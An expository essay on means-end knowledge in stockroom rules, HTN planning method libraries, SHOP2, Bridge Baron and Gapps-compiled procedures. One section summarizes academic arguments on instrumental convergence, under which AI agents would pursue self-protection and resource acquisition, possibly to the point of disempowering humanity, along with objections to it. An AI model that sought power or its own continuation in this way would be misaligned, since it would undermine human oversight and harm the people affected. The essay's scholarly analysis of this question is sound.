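# Means-end knowledge stored in procedures, runbooks and planning method libraries

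## Reasoning from ends to means, and the places it can be kept

Means-end knowledge is the knowledge that an action or resource serves a particular end under certain conditions. Organizations store a good deal of it in checklists, operating procedures, runbooks (written steps for running a computer service or dealing with its failures) and the method libraries of planning software. Someone who follows such a document can do the useful thing without working out why it is useful.

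For example, a stockroom clerk may follow a rule to order spare parts whenever stock falls to three weeks' usage, and to order enough to bring it up to six. A clerk asked why three weeks, or why six, can only point to the rule. IBM's *IMPACT* (1962), a manual on inventory control for distributors, gives this as a typical directive and explains how managers came to issue such rules. Their policy had been to keep stocks as low as good customer service allowed. Clerks could not tell how low stocks should be or how good service had to be, so they relied on trial and error, which was expensive and often led to wrong decisions. Executives therefore made the decision routine by setting fixed rules.

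Instrumental reasoning, or means-end reasoning, is working out what to do, acquire or protect because it serves some further end. Way's *Instrumental Rationality* gives the example of someone who decides to give up smoking and, if rational, stops buying cigarettes and spends less time around smokers. The managers reasoned this way (parts on the shelf keep customers served, but they tie up capital), and the clerk did not have to repeat their reasoning. The rule they passed to the clerk is an artifact, meaning a lasting, reusable written or coded thing that guides action, with the managers as its author and the clerk as its reader. A step's rationale is the reason it serves an end, and the clerk's rule does not include one.

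A live reasoner is a person or program that works out means to ends while the action is under way. An example is a buyer who looks at the shelf, considers the supplier's delivery time and the cost of an idle machine, and then decides. The clerk thinks on the job about whether the count has reached three weeks' usage, but not about what the stock is for. A goal-representing component is a part of a system that holds a description of the end and uses it to choose or revise means. A mission statement on the stockroom wall describes an end, but it is not a goal-representing component if nobody consults it when setting order levels.

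### Four grades of content

Artifacts vary in how much of the reasoning behind them they preserve. One may record an action alone, or with its conditions, a subgoal or its reason. A rule for reordering stock can take any of these four forms. Suppose a workshop uses 100 pump seals a week and its supplier's delivery time rises from three weeks to five.

| Content | The rule in this form | What the clerk can do when delivery slows |
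|---|---|---|
| Action alone | Order 300 seals. | Repeat the order, whatever the shelf holds. |
| Action with conditions | When stock is down to 300 seals, order 300. | Order at 300 as before. The next delivery comes two weeks after the shelf has emptied. |
| Action with subgoal | When stock is down to 300, order 300, so that the shelf never runs empty. | See that the rule has failed, and report it or guess at a higher number. |
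| Action with reason | Seals go at 100 a week and delivery takes three weeks, so an order at 300 arrives just as the shelf empties. An empty shelf stops repairs. | Multiply 100 by five and order at 500, counting seals already on order. |

In *Optimal Inventory Policy*, Arrow, Harris and Marschak (1951) derived a rule for ordering stock from a stated goal, the greatest net benefit to whoever holds the stock. If demand is a steady x units per week and delivery takes τ weeks, stock should be reordered when it falls to xτ units.

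The best order size balances the cost of handling orders against the cost of holding stock. Suppose each order costs K to handle, whatever its size, holding one unit for a week costs 2c, and there are no bulk discounts. If θ weeks pass between orders, stock falls from xθ to zero and averages xθ/2, so holding it costs cxθ a week, while handling costs K/θ a week. The sum is smallest when θ = √(K/cx), which makes the best order √(Kx/c) units. An order of three weeks' usage, like the clerk's, is therefore the cheapest only if √(K/cx) is three.

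Managers in the companies IBM had in mind judged the rule by whether stock and service seemed "right", without analysing whether two weeks and five might do better. If they wanted better service, they could change the three to a four, then wait weeks or months to learn how much it had helped and what it had cost. An artifact may therefore lack a reason because its author never had a complete one. Reasons also get lost between author and reader, as happens with requests for computing capacity at Google.

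A reader who knows the subgoal of a rule can notice when the rule fails, but to repair it, the reader also needs to know the reason for it or make a good guess. The whole derivation still doesn't need to be on every stock card, since a clerk who had to minimize a cost function before each order would be slow and would sometimes get it wrong.

### What a system can contain without stating it

Means-end knowledge can also be found outside an artifact's text. The philosopher Daniel Dennett reported that the designer of a chess program complained that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful because an opponent could usually chase that queen around the board. Yet nothing in the program amounted to an instruction or a belief that the queen should come out early. Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, discussed the story and asked where the information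 was, then.

Means-end knowledge may lie in the order of a procedure's steps. A program that diagnoses faulty circuits might check the capacitors only after verifying the power supply. When it reaches the capacitors, its state carries the information that the power supply is sound, though no entry in memory records this. A chess program's habit of bringing its queen out too early could arise in a similar way. Suppose the program considers the lowest-rated pieces first and moves on to the queen only when no lesser piece has a good enough move. If its scoring also favours aggressive moves, which are scarce early in a game, it will turn to the queen too soon.

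The information may instead lie partly in the surroundings. Cummins imagines directions to a house that consist only of left and right turns and counts of intersections. Nobody could work out the address from the directions alone, but they lead to the house when followed on the right streets. If they use parked cars as landmarks, they work on most evenings but occasionally lead to the wrong place. In chess, the opponents' play can have the same role as the streets. The program has poor tactics for controlling the centre, good opponents exploit them, and the queen has to come out early to protect the knights, although neither the programmer nor the program had early queen moves as a goal.

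The clerk's rule depends on its surroundings in this way. Three weeks' usage is a sensible level because a certain supplier delivers in three weeks. That delivery time depends on the supplier's trucks and orders, so it can change without any change to the stock card.

Cummins also considers a program that does contain the instruction to deploy the queen early. The programmer believed that this was good chess. On Cummins's account, the program does not believe this, because it executes the rule without representing it. It therefore cannot use the rule as a premise in reasoning or revise it in the light of evidence. The same is true of an automatic reordering program with the number 300 in its code. The human clerk can at least read the rule, quote it and object to it.

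Having a rule in memory differs from having the belief behind it. Cummins compares an expert's rule, "if the appliance doesn't start, find out whether it is plugged in", with a novice's belief that an unplugged appliance won't start. The expert knows what to do, while a novice with only the belief must infer it, which takes some capacity for means-ends analysis, and will be slower and make different mistakes. The rule stores the action with its conditions rather than its reason, and is faster to use as long as those conditions hold.

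Dennett was content to describe a system by the beliefs that best predict its behaviour. Cummins doubted that one should do so without asking how those beliefs relate to what the system explicitly represents. Cummins's question seems more useful for organizations. Two stockrooms may order identical parts on identical days for years, even though staff in one follow a rule and staff in the other reason about what to order. Predicting next week's order will not reveal this difference, but a change of supplier will.

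Explicitness also depends on the reader. Kirsh (1990), in *When is Information Explicitly Represented?*, argued that the less computation a given reader needs to extract information, the more explicit it is for that reader, and that it is fully explicit when the reader can get it at once. "The fifth root of 3125" and "5" denote the same number, but most readers have to calculate it from the first expression. Someone who has memorized the powers of five can get it almost as easily from the first as from the second.

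On this measure, an artifact can contain a rationale that is very hard for its reader to recover. Arrow and colleagues observed that earlier writers had set stock levels by fixing an acceptable chance of running out, and that any such choice rests on an implicit valuation of the damage a shortage would do. In the simplest version of their model with uncertain demand, a shortage costs a fixed penalty A, each unit costs k to buy and carry, and the best stock S satisfies f(S) = k/A, where f is the probability density of demand. An analyst can use the same formula to work out A from a stock level already chosen. If k is $2 and the density at that level is 0.001, the penalty is $2,000. The clerk could not work out that figure from the stock card, and perhaps no manager ever had it in mind. The calculation gives the penalty that would make the chosen level correct, but doesn't show that anyone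 assumed it.

### Instrumental convergence, and what it assumes

Spare parts are a resource, and AI theorists have a general argument for why goal-directed systems gather resources. Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain "drives", including self-protection and resource acquisition, unless something explicitly counteracts them. Bostrom (2012) stated the idea in *The Superintelligent Will* as the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain means because those means raise the chances of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. For example, an agent with almost any goal for next year can do more to achieve it if it still exists then.

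Tarsney (2025) formalized the thesis in decision theory in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* Tarsney's agent maximizes expected utility, and its goals come from a random draw that favours no outcome. It has more power when it can bring about a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes. If one position offers every option that another offers and more, the agent is more likely to choose the first than the second. If the first position extends the agent's options in every direction, the agent almost surely chooses it.

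Many pairs of positions are harder to rank, and Tarsney proved that no complete ranking by power can predict the choice between them. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One position lets the agent rule out any one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. Another lets it raise one outcome's chance to a half, with a sixth for each of the rest. An agent that is happy with every outcome but one does better in the first position, where it is certain to succeed, than in the second, where its chance is five in six. If the agent cares about only one outcome, the second position is better because it gives that outcome a chance of a half instead of a third. Tarsney concludes that the thesis contains some truth but may predict little about agents with unknown goals, except where they have a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power.

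Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects to the inference in Bostrom's statement, arguing that agents will not necessarily pursue something just because it would help with many goals, let alone to the point of disempowering humanity. Money would serve many of Thorstad's goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank to get it, because Thorstad also cares about other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Much of this objection still holds despite Tarsney's theorems, because they assume ignorance of the agent's goals and Tarsney grants that real AI agents may have values that disincline them to seek power.

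All of this concerns agents that work out for themselves which means serve their ends. Bostrom equates intelligence with skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, and expects agents with more of that skill to recognize useful means more often. In the stockroom, someone else recognized that the resource was useful, and the clerk pursues it by following a written rule. The rule also limits the clerk to six weeks' usage. Bostrom describes an agent without such a limit, whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips and which, if it gave up nothing to get resources, would keep acquiring them to recheck its work.

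### The question for the cases

Can an organization gather resources or protect itself when no part of it is currently working out why? Someone who says no might mean that part of the system must represent the goal while the system acts, or that someone or something must have represented it at some time. The stockroom example counts against the first requirement, because parts arrive and customers get served without anyone there thinking about service. It doesn't count against the second, because the managers had customer service in mind when they wrote the rule.

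The strength of the stockroom example depends on how long a period "while the system acts" covers. In the computerized system that IBM proposed, a program compares the stock with the order point after every withdrawal. About once a month it makes a new forecast and resets the order point, weighing the cost of lost sales against the cost of holding stock. About twice a year it recalculates order quantities to give the lowest total cost. When placing a single order, the program only compares the stock with the order point and looks up the order quantity. Over half a year, however, the system includes a part that holds a description of an end, lowest total cost, and revises the means accordingly. Any claim that an organization is running without a goal-representing component therefore needs to specify a period.

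The historical demand is harder to test. Managers who keep whichever number seems right have represented the end, but they may never have worked out how the number serves it. Stranger cases are conceivable, in which a useful practice survives though its reasons never had an author at all. To sort the cases, it helps to put the same five questions to each artifact:

1. What does it contain: the action alone, or also its conditions, a subgoal or a reason?
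2. What does it leave out, and is the missing part somewhere else, such as the reader's training or the surroundings?
3. Who wrote it, and did that author work out the reason or take the step over from someone else?
4. Who reads it, and how much of the reasoning can that reader recover?
5. When circumstances change, does anyone notice, and can whoever notices repair it?

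## Hand-written method libraries in hierarchical task network planning

Unlike a clerk applying the single rule on a stock card, planning software can combine hundreds of rules into plans that nobody wrote down beforehand. In hierarchical task network (HTN) planning, people write a library of methods, which are recipes for breaking a task into smaller tasks, and a program applies them until only directly executable actions remain. According to *SHOP2* (Nau, Au and colleagues, 2011), the methods generally describe the "standard operating procedures" of a field. The library is the artifact, its programmers are the author, and the planning program is the reader. The program has no training or common sense, so all its means-end knowledge has to come from the library, the problem it receives or its own search.

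### States, operators, tasks and methods

*Complexity Results for HTN Planning* (Erol, Hendler and Nau, 1994) gave the field exact definitions. It defines a state as a list of atoms, which are simple statements such as "truck 1 is at the depot". Atoms on the list are true and all others are false.

An operator describes an action by its preconditions and effects. Let E⁺ be the atoms the action makes true and E⁻ those it makes false. The action is possible in a state s only if its preconditions hold in s, and it then leads to the state (s − E⁻) ∪ E⁺.

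A primitive task is one that an operator carries out directly, such as turning on a switch. A compound task, such as building a house, involves several other tasks. A goal task is to make a condition true, such as having a house. A task network is a collection of tasks with constraints on their order, the values of their variables, and what must be true before, after or between them.

A method is a pair (α, d), where α is a compound or goal task and d is a task network. It means that one way to accomplish α is to accomplish every task in d without violating d's constraints. A task can have any number of methods.

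A planning problem consists of a task network, an initial state, and a domain of operators and methods. If the network contains only primitive tasks, a solution is any ordering of them that satisfies the constraints and is executable from the initial state. If it contains other tasks, the planner replaces one of them with the network from one of that task's methods. A plan solves the original network if and only if it solves some network produced by such a replacement.

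In the simplest form that Nau and colleagues use, a method consists of a task, a precondition and subtasks. This is the "action with conditions" grade of the stockroom rule. The form has no place for a reason. An author can add one as a comment in the file, but the planner ignores it.

### How SHOP builds a plan

SHOP (Simple Hierarchical Ordered Planner), which a group at the University of Maryland published in 1999, is among the simplest HTN planners. It tracks the current state, an ordered list of remaining tasks and the plan so far.

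1. If the task list is empty, return the plan.
2. Otherwise, take the first task on the list.
3. If the task is primitive, look for an operator whose preconditions hold in the current state. Add the action to the plan, update the state with its effects, delete the task from the list and go back to step 1. If no operator applies, this attempt has failed.
4. If the task is compound, look for methods whose preconditions hold. Choose one, put its subtasks at the front of the list in place of the task, and go back to step 1. If no method applies, this attempt has failed.
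5. After a failure, return to the most recent choice that still has an untried alternative. Restore the state, the list and the plan as they were at that point, and try the alternative. If there is none left anywhere, report that no plan exists.

*Success in Spades* (Smith, Nau and Throop, 1998) illustrates methods with the task of seeing a film. One method is to go to the cinema, get a ticket, watch the film and go home. Another is to go to a shop, buy the video, go home and watch it. The only method given for going anywhere is to unlock a bicycle, ride it and lock it again.

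Suppose that getting a ticket requires an unsold seat and the cinema is full. SHOP may start with the cinema method and plan to unlock the bicycle, ride to the cinema and lock up. The operator for getting a ticket then does not apply, so SHOP drops all three actions, puts the bicycle back at home in its description of the world, and tries the video method, which produces a plan of eight actions ending in front of the television. All of this happens during planning, before any action is carried out. If the author had made an unsold seat a precondition of the cinema method, SHOP would have skipped that method and planned only for the video.

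SHOP generates actions in execution order, so it has already computed the state in which each action will take place. Preconditions can therefore include arithmetic, logical inference and calls to other programs. Its successor, SHOP2, also generates actions in execution order but can interleave the subtasks of different tasks.

In an example from Nau and colleagues, two packages need transport and two trucks are free. Interleaving can lead the planner to assign one truck to both packages. To prevent this, the method for dispatching a truck includes a step called "reserve", which deletes the statement that the truck is available, so the planner has to use the other truck for the second package. Nau and colleagues explain the step in their paper, but the method doesn't record the reason for it. If a later programmer thought the step was pointless and removed it, the planner would give no warning.

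### From NOAH to SHOP2

Some earlier planners recorded more about what each step was for. The first was NOAH, which Earl Sacerdoti built at the research institute SRI. In *The Nonlinear Nature of Plans* (1975), Sacerdoti introduced the procedural net, which represents a plan as a partial ordering of actions, so the planner need not fix their order early. His longer report, *A Structure For Plans and Behavior* (1975), stated that NOAH's major goal was to provide a framework for storing expertise about actions.

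*Generating Project Networks* (Tate, 1977) described NONLIN, an Edinburgh planner for projects such as building houses. The earlier planner NOAH could not undo its choice of method or step order, so it could not solve some simple block-stacking problems. NONLIN kept the alternatives so it could return to them. Its methods were also declarative descriptions, whereas NOAH's were program code.

Tate's descriptions separated the conditions that an expert must bring about from those that the expert relies on others to meet. A carpet layer is responsible for getting the carpet to the site, but expects someone else to have laid the floorboards. Another type of condition restricts when the planner should consider a method. In block stacking, a method for clearing a block by moving whatever is on top of it should apply only if something is on top. Otherwise the planner could put a block there just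 to take it off again.

NONLIN also maintained a table called the Goal Structure. For each condition that had to hold at some step, the table listed the earlier steps that could make it true. An entry might record that the scaffolding had to be up at step 6 and that step 4 put it up. If a storm then brought the scaffolding down, a supervisor could see from the entry whether any remaining work needed it. Tate noted that this information would be hard to extract from the plan itself and was valuable for monitoring its execution. In *The Less Obvious Side of NONLIN* (1983), he counted the table among the system's most important contributions and wrote that the method language reflected the "intent" of each part of a plan. In the terms of the stockroom table, NONLIN stored actions with their subgoals, but not the reason anyone wanted the house.

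*UMCP*, by Erol, Hendler and Nau, then supplied a planning procedure with proofs that it is sound and complete. Any plan it returns accomplishes the tasks, and if it reports failure, no plan exists. Both guarantees are relative to the operators and methods it receives. UMCP's formalism, like the one in the complexity paper, includes goal tasks, whereas SHOP has only tasks to perform. SHOP also needs no table like NONLIN's, because it checks each condition directly against a known state. This makes the planner simpler, but its plan is a list of actions with no record of which condition each was meant to establish.

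SHOP2 won one of the top four awards at the 2002 International Planning Competition. *Provenance-Based Assessment of Plans in Context* (2020) mentions later uses in air operations, cyber security and synthetic biology experiments, and a successor, SHOP3, that appeared in 2019.

### Plans that reach the goal and still do not count

Classical planning, also called STRIPS-style planning after a program from 1971, starts from a description of the desired state. Any executable sequence of actions that ends in such a state is a valid plan. In HTN planning, a sequence is valid only if the methods generate it.

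Erol and colleagues give the example of someone without a driver's licence who wants to be in New York. A classical planner that knows about driving lessons could return a plan to take lessons, pass the test and drive there. A library author may find this absurd and write an HTN driving method that works only if the traveller already has a licence. The library then excludes the plan, although that plan would reach the goal. This one constraint encodes the author's means-end reasoning that getting a licence is not a sensible way to make this trip, but does not explain it.

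Some tasks cannot be fully described by a goal state. Buying a house achieves the goal of having one but does not accomplish the task of building one. A round trip to New York ends where it began, so a classical planner given only the final location as its goal would return an empty plan.

Stored methods greatly reduce search. Nau and colleagues report that planners with hand-written domain knowledge have quickly solved problems orders of magnitude more complicated than those fully automated planners typically solve. Such knowledge can sometimes reduce planning time from exponential to polynomial in problem size.

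A hierarchical task network planner has no independent standard for checking its method library. At the planning competition in 2000, the SHOP team wrote its domain descriptions by hand and made mistakes in two of them. SHOP returned incorrect plans, and the judges disqualified it from both domains. SHOP's soundness proof did not guard against these mistakes because it covers only the step from library to plan. For SHOP2, the team wrote a program that translated the competition's official operators into a correct starting point, and people then added methods by hand.

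### Expressive power and undecidability

In 1994, Erol and colleagues proved that every classical planning problem has an HTN equivalent with the same solutions, but that some HTN problems have no classical equivalent. Until then, some researchers had regarded methods as a mere "efficiency hack", and many had assumed that classical planning could do anything HTN planning could.

Their translation from classical to HTN planning uses a single compound task t. For every action f, there is a method that replaces t with f followed by t, and one last method replaces t with a dummy action that changes nothing. A constraint requires the goal to hold at the end. The planner can then try any executable sequence of actions, with no guidance from the methods. An HTN method library can therefore specify every step, no steps, or anything in between. How much of the reasoning is stored in the library and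 how much is done during planning depends mainly on what the library's author wrote, and only partly on the planning algorithm.

Conversely, some HTN methods generate sets of plans that no classical problem can match. For example, a task "inspect" might have two methods. One replaces it with removing a cover, inspecting, and refitting a cover. The other replaces it with taking a look. Together they generate every plan that consists of n removals, a look and n refittings, in that order, for any n. No classical problem has exactly these plans as its solutions, because it has finitely many states and so cannot keep an unlimited count. In formal grammar terms, the solutions to a classical problem form a regular set, while HTN methods can generate any context-free set and even the intersection of two such sets. For some libraries, therefore, no description of the form "it does whatever reaches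 this state" fits the plans exactly. This is a stricter version of the difficulty with Dennett's approach, because even a complete record of the behaviour would not yield a goal of that form.

Erol and colleagues also proved that no program can decide, for every HTN problem, whether it has a plan. A systematic search will eventually find a plan if one exists, but may never end if none does. This holds even without variables and with at most two tasks in any method. The proof turns the rules of two context-free grammars into methods. Each action from one grammar produces a symbol, each action from the other consumes one, and the two kinds of action must alternate. A plan exists only if the grammars have a string in common, and no program can decide that for every pair of grammars.

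The result holds even when there are only finitely many states. A classical planner can ignore any plan that visits the same state twice, because cutting out the loop leaves a shorter plan for the same goal. An HTN planner cannot always do this, because the task itself may require passing through the same state many times, just as a round trip requires returning to the starting state.

This means that no automatic test can always determine in advance whether a library's methods can handle a given job. The question becomes decidable if no task can reappear, directly or indirectly, among its own subtasks, as in manufacturing, where workers make components and then assemble them. It is also decidable if all tasks have a fixed order.

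### Hierarchical goal networks

In 2012, Vikas Shivashankar, Ugur Kuter, Dana Nau and Ron Alford introduced hierarchical goal networks, a variant that restores goals in place of tasks. The planner works through a partially ordered set of goals, and a method breaks a goal into subgoals. If a goal is already true, the planner removes it. Otherwise, it looks for a method or a single action that would help achieve it.

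A task in SHOP is a name, and only a method or operator with a matching name can handle it. A goal, by contrast, is a statement about the world, so a planner can compare it with the effects of any action, including one the method writer had not thought of. Later hierarchical task network planners fall back on classical search when the library has no suitable method.

Erol and colleagues had already given goal tasks part of this behaviour by adding to each an implicit method that does nothing if the goal is already true. They also discussed discarding compound tasks and treating methods as advice on how to achieve goals. They considered this coherent but too restrictive, for reasons that the house and round-trip examples make clear. The restriction is an advantage, however, when a planner has to cope with circumstances that its method library no longer fits.

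### A library that keeps buying servers

Suppose a company wants its online service to survive the failure of two machines. An engineer works out that this takes two spare servers and writes the following library for SHOP2.

```
(:method (keep-service)
   ((spares ?n) (call >= ?n 2))
   ())

(:method (keep-service)
   ((spares ?n) (call < ?n 2))
   ((!acquire-server) (keep-service)))

(:operator (!acquire-server)
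   ((spares ?n) (assign ?m (call + ?n 1)))
   ((spares ?n))
   ((spares ?m)))
```

The task keep-service has two methods. One applies when there are at least two spares and does nothing. The other applies when there are fewer, and has the planner acquire a server and then repeat the task. The operator increases the number of spares by one. "Spares" means machines that the inventory lists as spare, so an idle production machine does not count. Starting with no spares, the planner proceeds as follows.

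| Spares | First task on the list | What the planner does | Purchases in the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | keep-service | Applies the method for fewer than two | 0 |
| 0 | acquire-server | Adds a purchase and sets spares to 1 | 1 |
| 1 | keep-service | Applies the method for fewer than two | 1 |
| 1 | acquire-server | Adds a purchase and sets spares to 2 | 2 |
| 2 | keep-service | Applies the method for at least two; the list is now empty | 2 |

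The planner's output includes buying two servers, but the library contains nothing about reliability, failures or customers. The name keep-service hints at the purpose to a human reader, but the planner would produce the same plan if the task were called t17.

The engineer then records in the state that the service no longer receives requests, and runs the planner again with no spares in stock. Both preconditions depend only on the number of spares, so every row of the table stays the same and the planner buys two servers for a service that nobody uses. It will keep buying servers whenever the count falls below two, until someone edits the library.

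Stating a goal does not by itself solve the problem. Suppose the machines in production have just enough capacity for 900 requests a second. The company could give a classical planner either the engineer's subgoal or the reason behind it, along with operators for buying machines and facts about each machine's capacity.

| What the planner receives | At 900 requests a second | At no requests |
|---|---|---|
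| The keep-service methods | Buys two servers | Buys two servers |
| The goal "at least two spares" | Buys two servers | Buys two servers |
| The goal "every request gets an answer, even with two machines down" | Buys two servers | Buys nothing |

If there are no requests, the last of these goals already holds in the initial state, so the empty plan achieves it. With "at least two spares" as the goal, the planner represents an end and searches for means to it, but that end is itself only a means, and only the engineer knows how it connects to the service. A goal-representing component can therefore protect against a change only if its goal is far enough up the chain of reasons.

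The methods and the goal "at least two spares" give the same result in both columns because the test in the first method works like a goal. The repetition cannot stop until there are two spares, so every finished plan ends with at least two. An observer could predict every purchase by supposing that the planner wanted two spares. The methods and the goal give different results when a new means becomes available. If the company adds an operator for leasing a server at a tenth of the price, a classical planner can use it to reach two spares, but SHOP2 will keep buying servers because none of its methods includes leasing.

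The engineer who writes the library must also supply even the simplest facts. If the engineer had forgotten to write that acquiring a server raises the number of spares, the count would stay at zero, and the planner would keep adding purchases and never return a plan.

### The methods in Bridge Baron

Bridge Baron, a commercial program for the card game bridge, contained a much larger library. In bridge, two pairs of players compete to win tricks. One player, the declarer, plays their own cards and their partner's, which lie face up on the table, but cannot see the opponents' cards. Players know a number of standard ploys, such as the finesse, in which the declarer tries to win a trick with a queen although an opponent holds the king. This works if that opponent has to play before the queen appears.

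According to Smith and colleagues, one graduate student did all the programming for the planner. The student discussed what knowledge to include with two other people, and occasionally with at least two more. The student began a first version in 1991, wrote nine thousand lines, abandoned almost all of them in 1993 and started again. The version sold in Bridge Baron 8 had 91 named tasks and at least 400 methods, covering techniques such as several kinds of finesse, drawing trumps and discarding worthless cards. The team left out endplays and squeezes, two well-known techniques, because they are relatively rare.

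Bridge players had worked out, named and written about the ploys in this library long before it was built. The team's contribution was to state exactly when each ploy applies and what its steps are. For a finesse alone, the program could distinguish 26 situations.

An average deal has about 2.3 × 10²⁴ possible endings if a program considers every card that each player might play. Considering only the ploys in the library reduces this to about 26,000, few enough to examine them all.

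In February 1997 the team tested the planner on 1,000 random deals, playing each once with the planner as declarer and once with an older version of Bridge Baron. The planner did better on 250 deals and worse on 191, with 559 ties. In July a pre-release version of Bridge Baron 8 won the world championship for bridge programs against four competitors. Smith, Nau and Throop later reported that all subsequent commercial releases used the planning code. Levy reports in *The Baron Barclay/OKbridge World Computer Bridge Championships II* that Matt Ginsberg's program GIB, which had come last in 1997, won in 1998 in a field of seven. GIB relied much less on named ploys, and instead dealt out the hidden cards in many random ways and searched for the best play in each.

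Bridge suits a stored library because its rules do not change, and Smith and colleagues say that knowledge about the game changes infrequently. A finesse that was sound when the student programmed it is still sound. But the engineer's rule about spare servers depends on demand, prices and failure rates, all of which can change within a month.

### What the planner still works out for itself

With keep-service, exactly one method applies for any given number of spares, so the planner chooses a method without means-end reasoning. It only compares that number with a threshold, much as the stockroom clerk does.

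When several options for a task are applicable, SHOP2 takes the first one whose conditions hold, according to *An Overview of Hierarchical Task Network Planning* (2014). The order in which the library's author listed the options therefore determines the choice, unless the planner later reaches a dead end. By backtracking, the planner can work out something that nobody put in the library, for example that a plan to go to the cinema tonight fails because there is no ticket. It can thus reason during planning about whether the means are feasible, but not about whether they serve an end, because it has no description of the purpose of seeing the film.

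SHOP2 lets method writers attach a cost to each action and a formula for deciding which alternative to try first, such as the plane with the lowest estimated cost. The planner can also keep searching after it finds one plan and look for the plan with the lowest total cost. In that case it has a description of an end, low cost, and uses it to select means.

Meneguzzi, Buchweitz and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Task Network Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, had nine language models write such guidance for seven standard domains. For each domain, a model wrote a program that estimates how many actions the remaining tasks will take. With a setup fixed in advance, the planner solved more problems than with either of two established general-purpose estimates. The models wrote only the estimates, and the methods came with the benchmark. The improved planner is better at finding a short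 way through a library, and the library still determines which ways there are. (Programs can also write the methods themselves, starting from a stated goal.)

Bridge Baron does considerably more reasoning during play. In one of Smith and colleagues' examples, the declarer can either try a finesse or play the cards that are certain to win. Playing the certain winners leads to a score of −100. The finesse leads to +620 if the king is well placed and −200 if it is not, and the two are about equally likely, so its expected score is (620 − 200)/2 = +210. The program has a high score as its end, predicts what each means would achieve, and chooses the finesse because its expected score is higher. This is full means-end reasoning, and it makes up for the lack of stated reasons in the methods. The program does not need a record of why a finesse is generally a good idea if it can calculate that this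 one is worth 310 points more than the alternative.

It can make this calculation only for ploys in its library. It doesn't consider a higher-scoring endplay outside the library unless another ploy happens to involve playing the same cards. The same limit applies to keep-service when prices are added. A planner looking for the cheapest plan could choose the cheaper of two suppliers if the engineer had written a method for each, but starting with an empty stock, it would still buy two servers because the methods generate no plan with fewer.

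## Procedures that a program derives from a stated goal

The engineer who wrote keep-service did all the reasoning that led from the goal of a reliable service to the use of two spare servers, and the planner received only the resulting methods. A program can do some of that reasoning. Given a stated goal, it works out which actions to take under which conditions and writes them down as a procedure. Another program can then carry out the procedure without any description of the goal.

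### Gapps and the two-rule server

A robot that sets its wheel speeds many times a second has no time to search for a plan before each movement. *Goals as Parallel Program Specifications* (Kaelbling, 1988) solves this problem by compiling goals before the robot starts. The programmer states a top-level goal and a set of goal-reduction rules in Kaelbling's language, Gapps. A compiler turns them into condition-action pairs, and then into the design of a circuit that selects the robot's actions.

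Gapps has three basic kinds of goal. The goal do(a) is to perform action a at once, ach(p) is to make the statement p true as soon as possible, and maint(p) is to keep p true for as long as possible. A rule of the form (defgoalr G H) means that any action that leads to H also leads to G. The compiler accepts the programmer's rules without checking that they are true.

Here are two rules for the server example, in slightly simplified notation:

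```
(defgoalr (ach survive-two-failures)
          (ach two-spares))

(defgoalr (ach two-spares)
          (if (fewer-than-two-spares)
              (do order 1)
              (do order 0)))
```

Given the goal (ach survive-two-failures), the compiler proceeds as follows.

1. The goal matches the head of the first rule, so the compiler replaces it with (ach two-spares).
2. The new goal matches the second rule, which has two branches. The compiler turns each branch into a small program with one condition and one action. At this point the condition is simply "true", so both actions are always allowed.
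3. The compiler adds the test for fewer than two spares to the condition of the first branch, and the opposite test to the condition of the other.
4. It puts the two pairs together.

| Condition | Action |
|---|---|
| Fewer than two spares | Order one server |
| Two or more spares | Order nothing |

On every cycle, the circuit outputs an action whose condition is true. The circuit may run many times a second, but a delivery takes days, so the count of spares has to include servers on order. Otherwise the circuit would place another order on every cycle until the first server arrived.

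The finished program makes the same purchases as keep-service but does not mention surviving failures. The compiler only matched the name "survive-two-failures" in the goal with the head of a rule, so any other name used in both places would have produced the same circuit. The knowledge that spare servers help a service survive failures is in the first rule, which a person wrote. If the company stops needing the service, the circuit will keep ordering servers, and so will any new circuit compiled from the same goal and rules.

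The compiler contributes more when there are several goals. One of Kaelbling's examples is a robot that can talk and push blocks. Its goals, in order of priority, are to avoid crashing, to get a block into a certain room, and to avoid bothering people. When it cannot satisfy all three, it gives up the last. The robot pushes the block itself for as long as it can. If the block is in a corner, the robot would hit the wall trying to get behind it, so it asks someone to move the block. The compiler has already combined the goals, and the circuit only finds the first condition that holds, though an observer might think the robot had just weighed its goals against each other.

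The compiler cannot always derive a complete program. For the goal of having both a hammer and a saw, it keeps only actions that the programs for each tool both allow. If the tools are in different rooms, there may be no such action, because the two programs send the robot in different directions. The programmer then has to add a rule to fetch the nearer tool first and hold on to it while fetching the other.

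Kaelbling showed that the compiler is correct, but only in a weak sense. An action counts as leading to an ach goal if it is consistent with the goal eventually coming true. Kaelbling would have preferred to require progress towards the goal, but found no good definition of progress that applied to every domain. A program can therefore meet the formal standard without ever reaching its goal, and the rule writer has to prevent this.

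### Situated automata

Gapps produces only the part of the robot that selects actions. A separate perception component keeps track of the world and supplies the conditions. Stanley Rosenschein and Kaelbling had already developed an approach to such machines called situated automata, in which a machine's state carries the information that p if p is true whenever the machine is in that state. For example, if a switch is on only when there are fewer than two spares, its "on" state carries the information that spares are short, and the machine does not need a sentence about spares in its memory.

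This formalizes Cummins's point about the fault-finding program, whose state shows that the power supply is sound although no entry in memory records it. Designers can describe such a machine in terms of what it knows and what it is trying to achieve, even if the machine itself contains neither description. But the description is true only in the environment the designers assumed. If staff start keeping broken servers on the spares shelf, the switch will still be off when the shelf holds two machines, but this will no longer show that two working spares are available.

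Kaelbling also allowed for goals that arrive while the robot is running. A Gapps program can have a standing goal of following orders, with rules for each type of command. The perception component can include a planner. In one sample program, the robot follows a plan if it has one, drives roughly towards the room if time is short, and otherwise sits still until a plan is ready. This version again has a component that represents goals, though Kaelbling thought most activity was too routine to need one.

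### Universal plans and Ginsberg's objection

With Gapps, people still write the rules that connect means to ends. In *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments*, Schoppers (1987) had a planner work out these connections from descriptions of what each action requires and changes. The resulting universal plan specifies what to do in every possible situation, and the environment determines which part the robot carries out. In Schoppers's example, a robot stacks blocks while a baby wanders around and knocks them over. After each disturbance, the robot finds the action for the new situation and continues without replanning.

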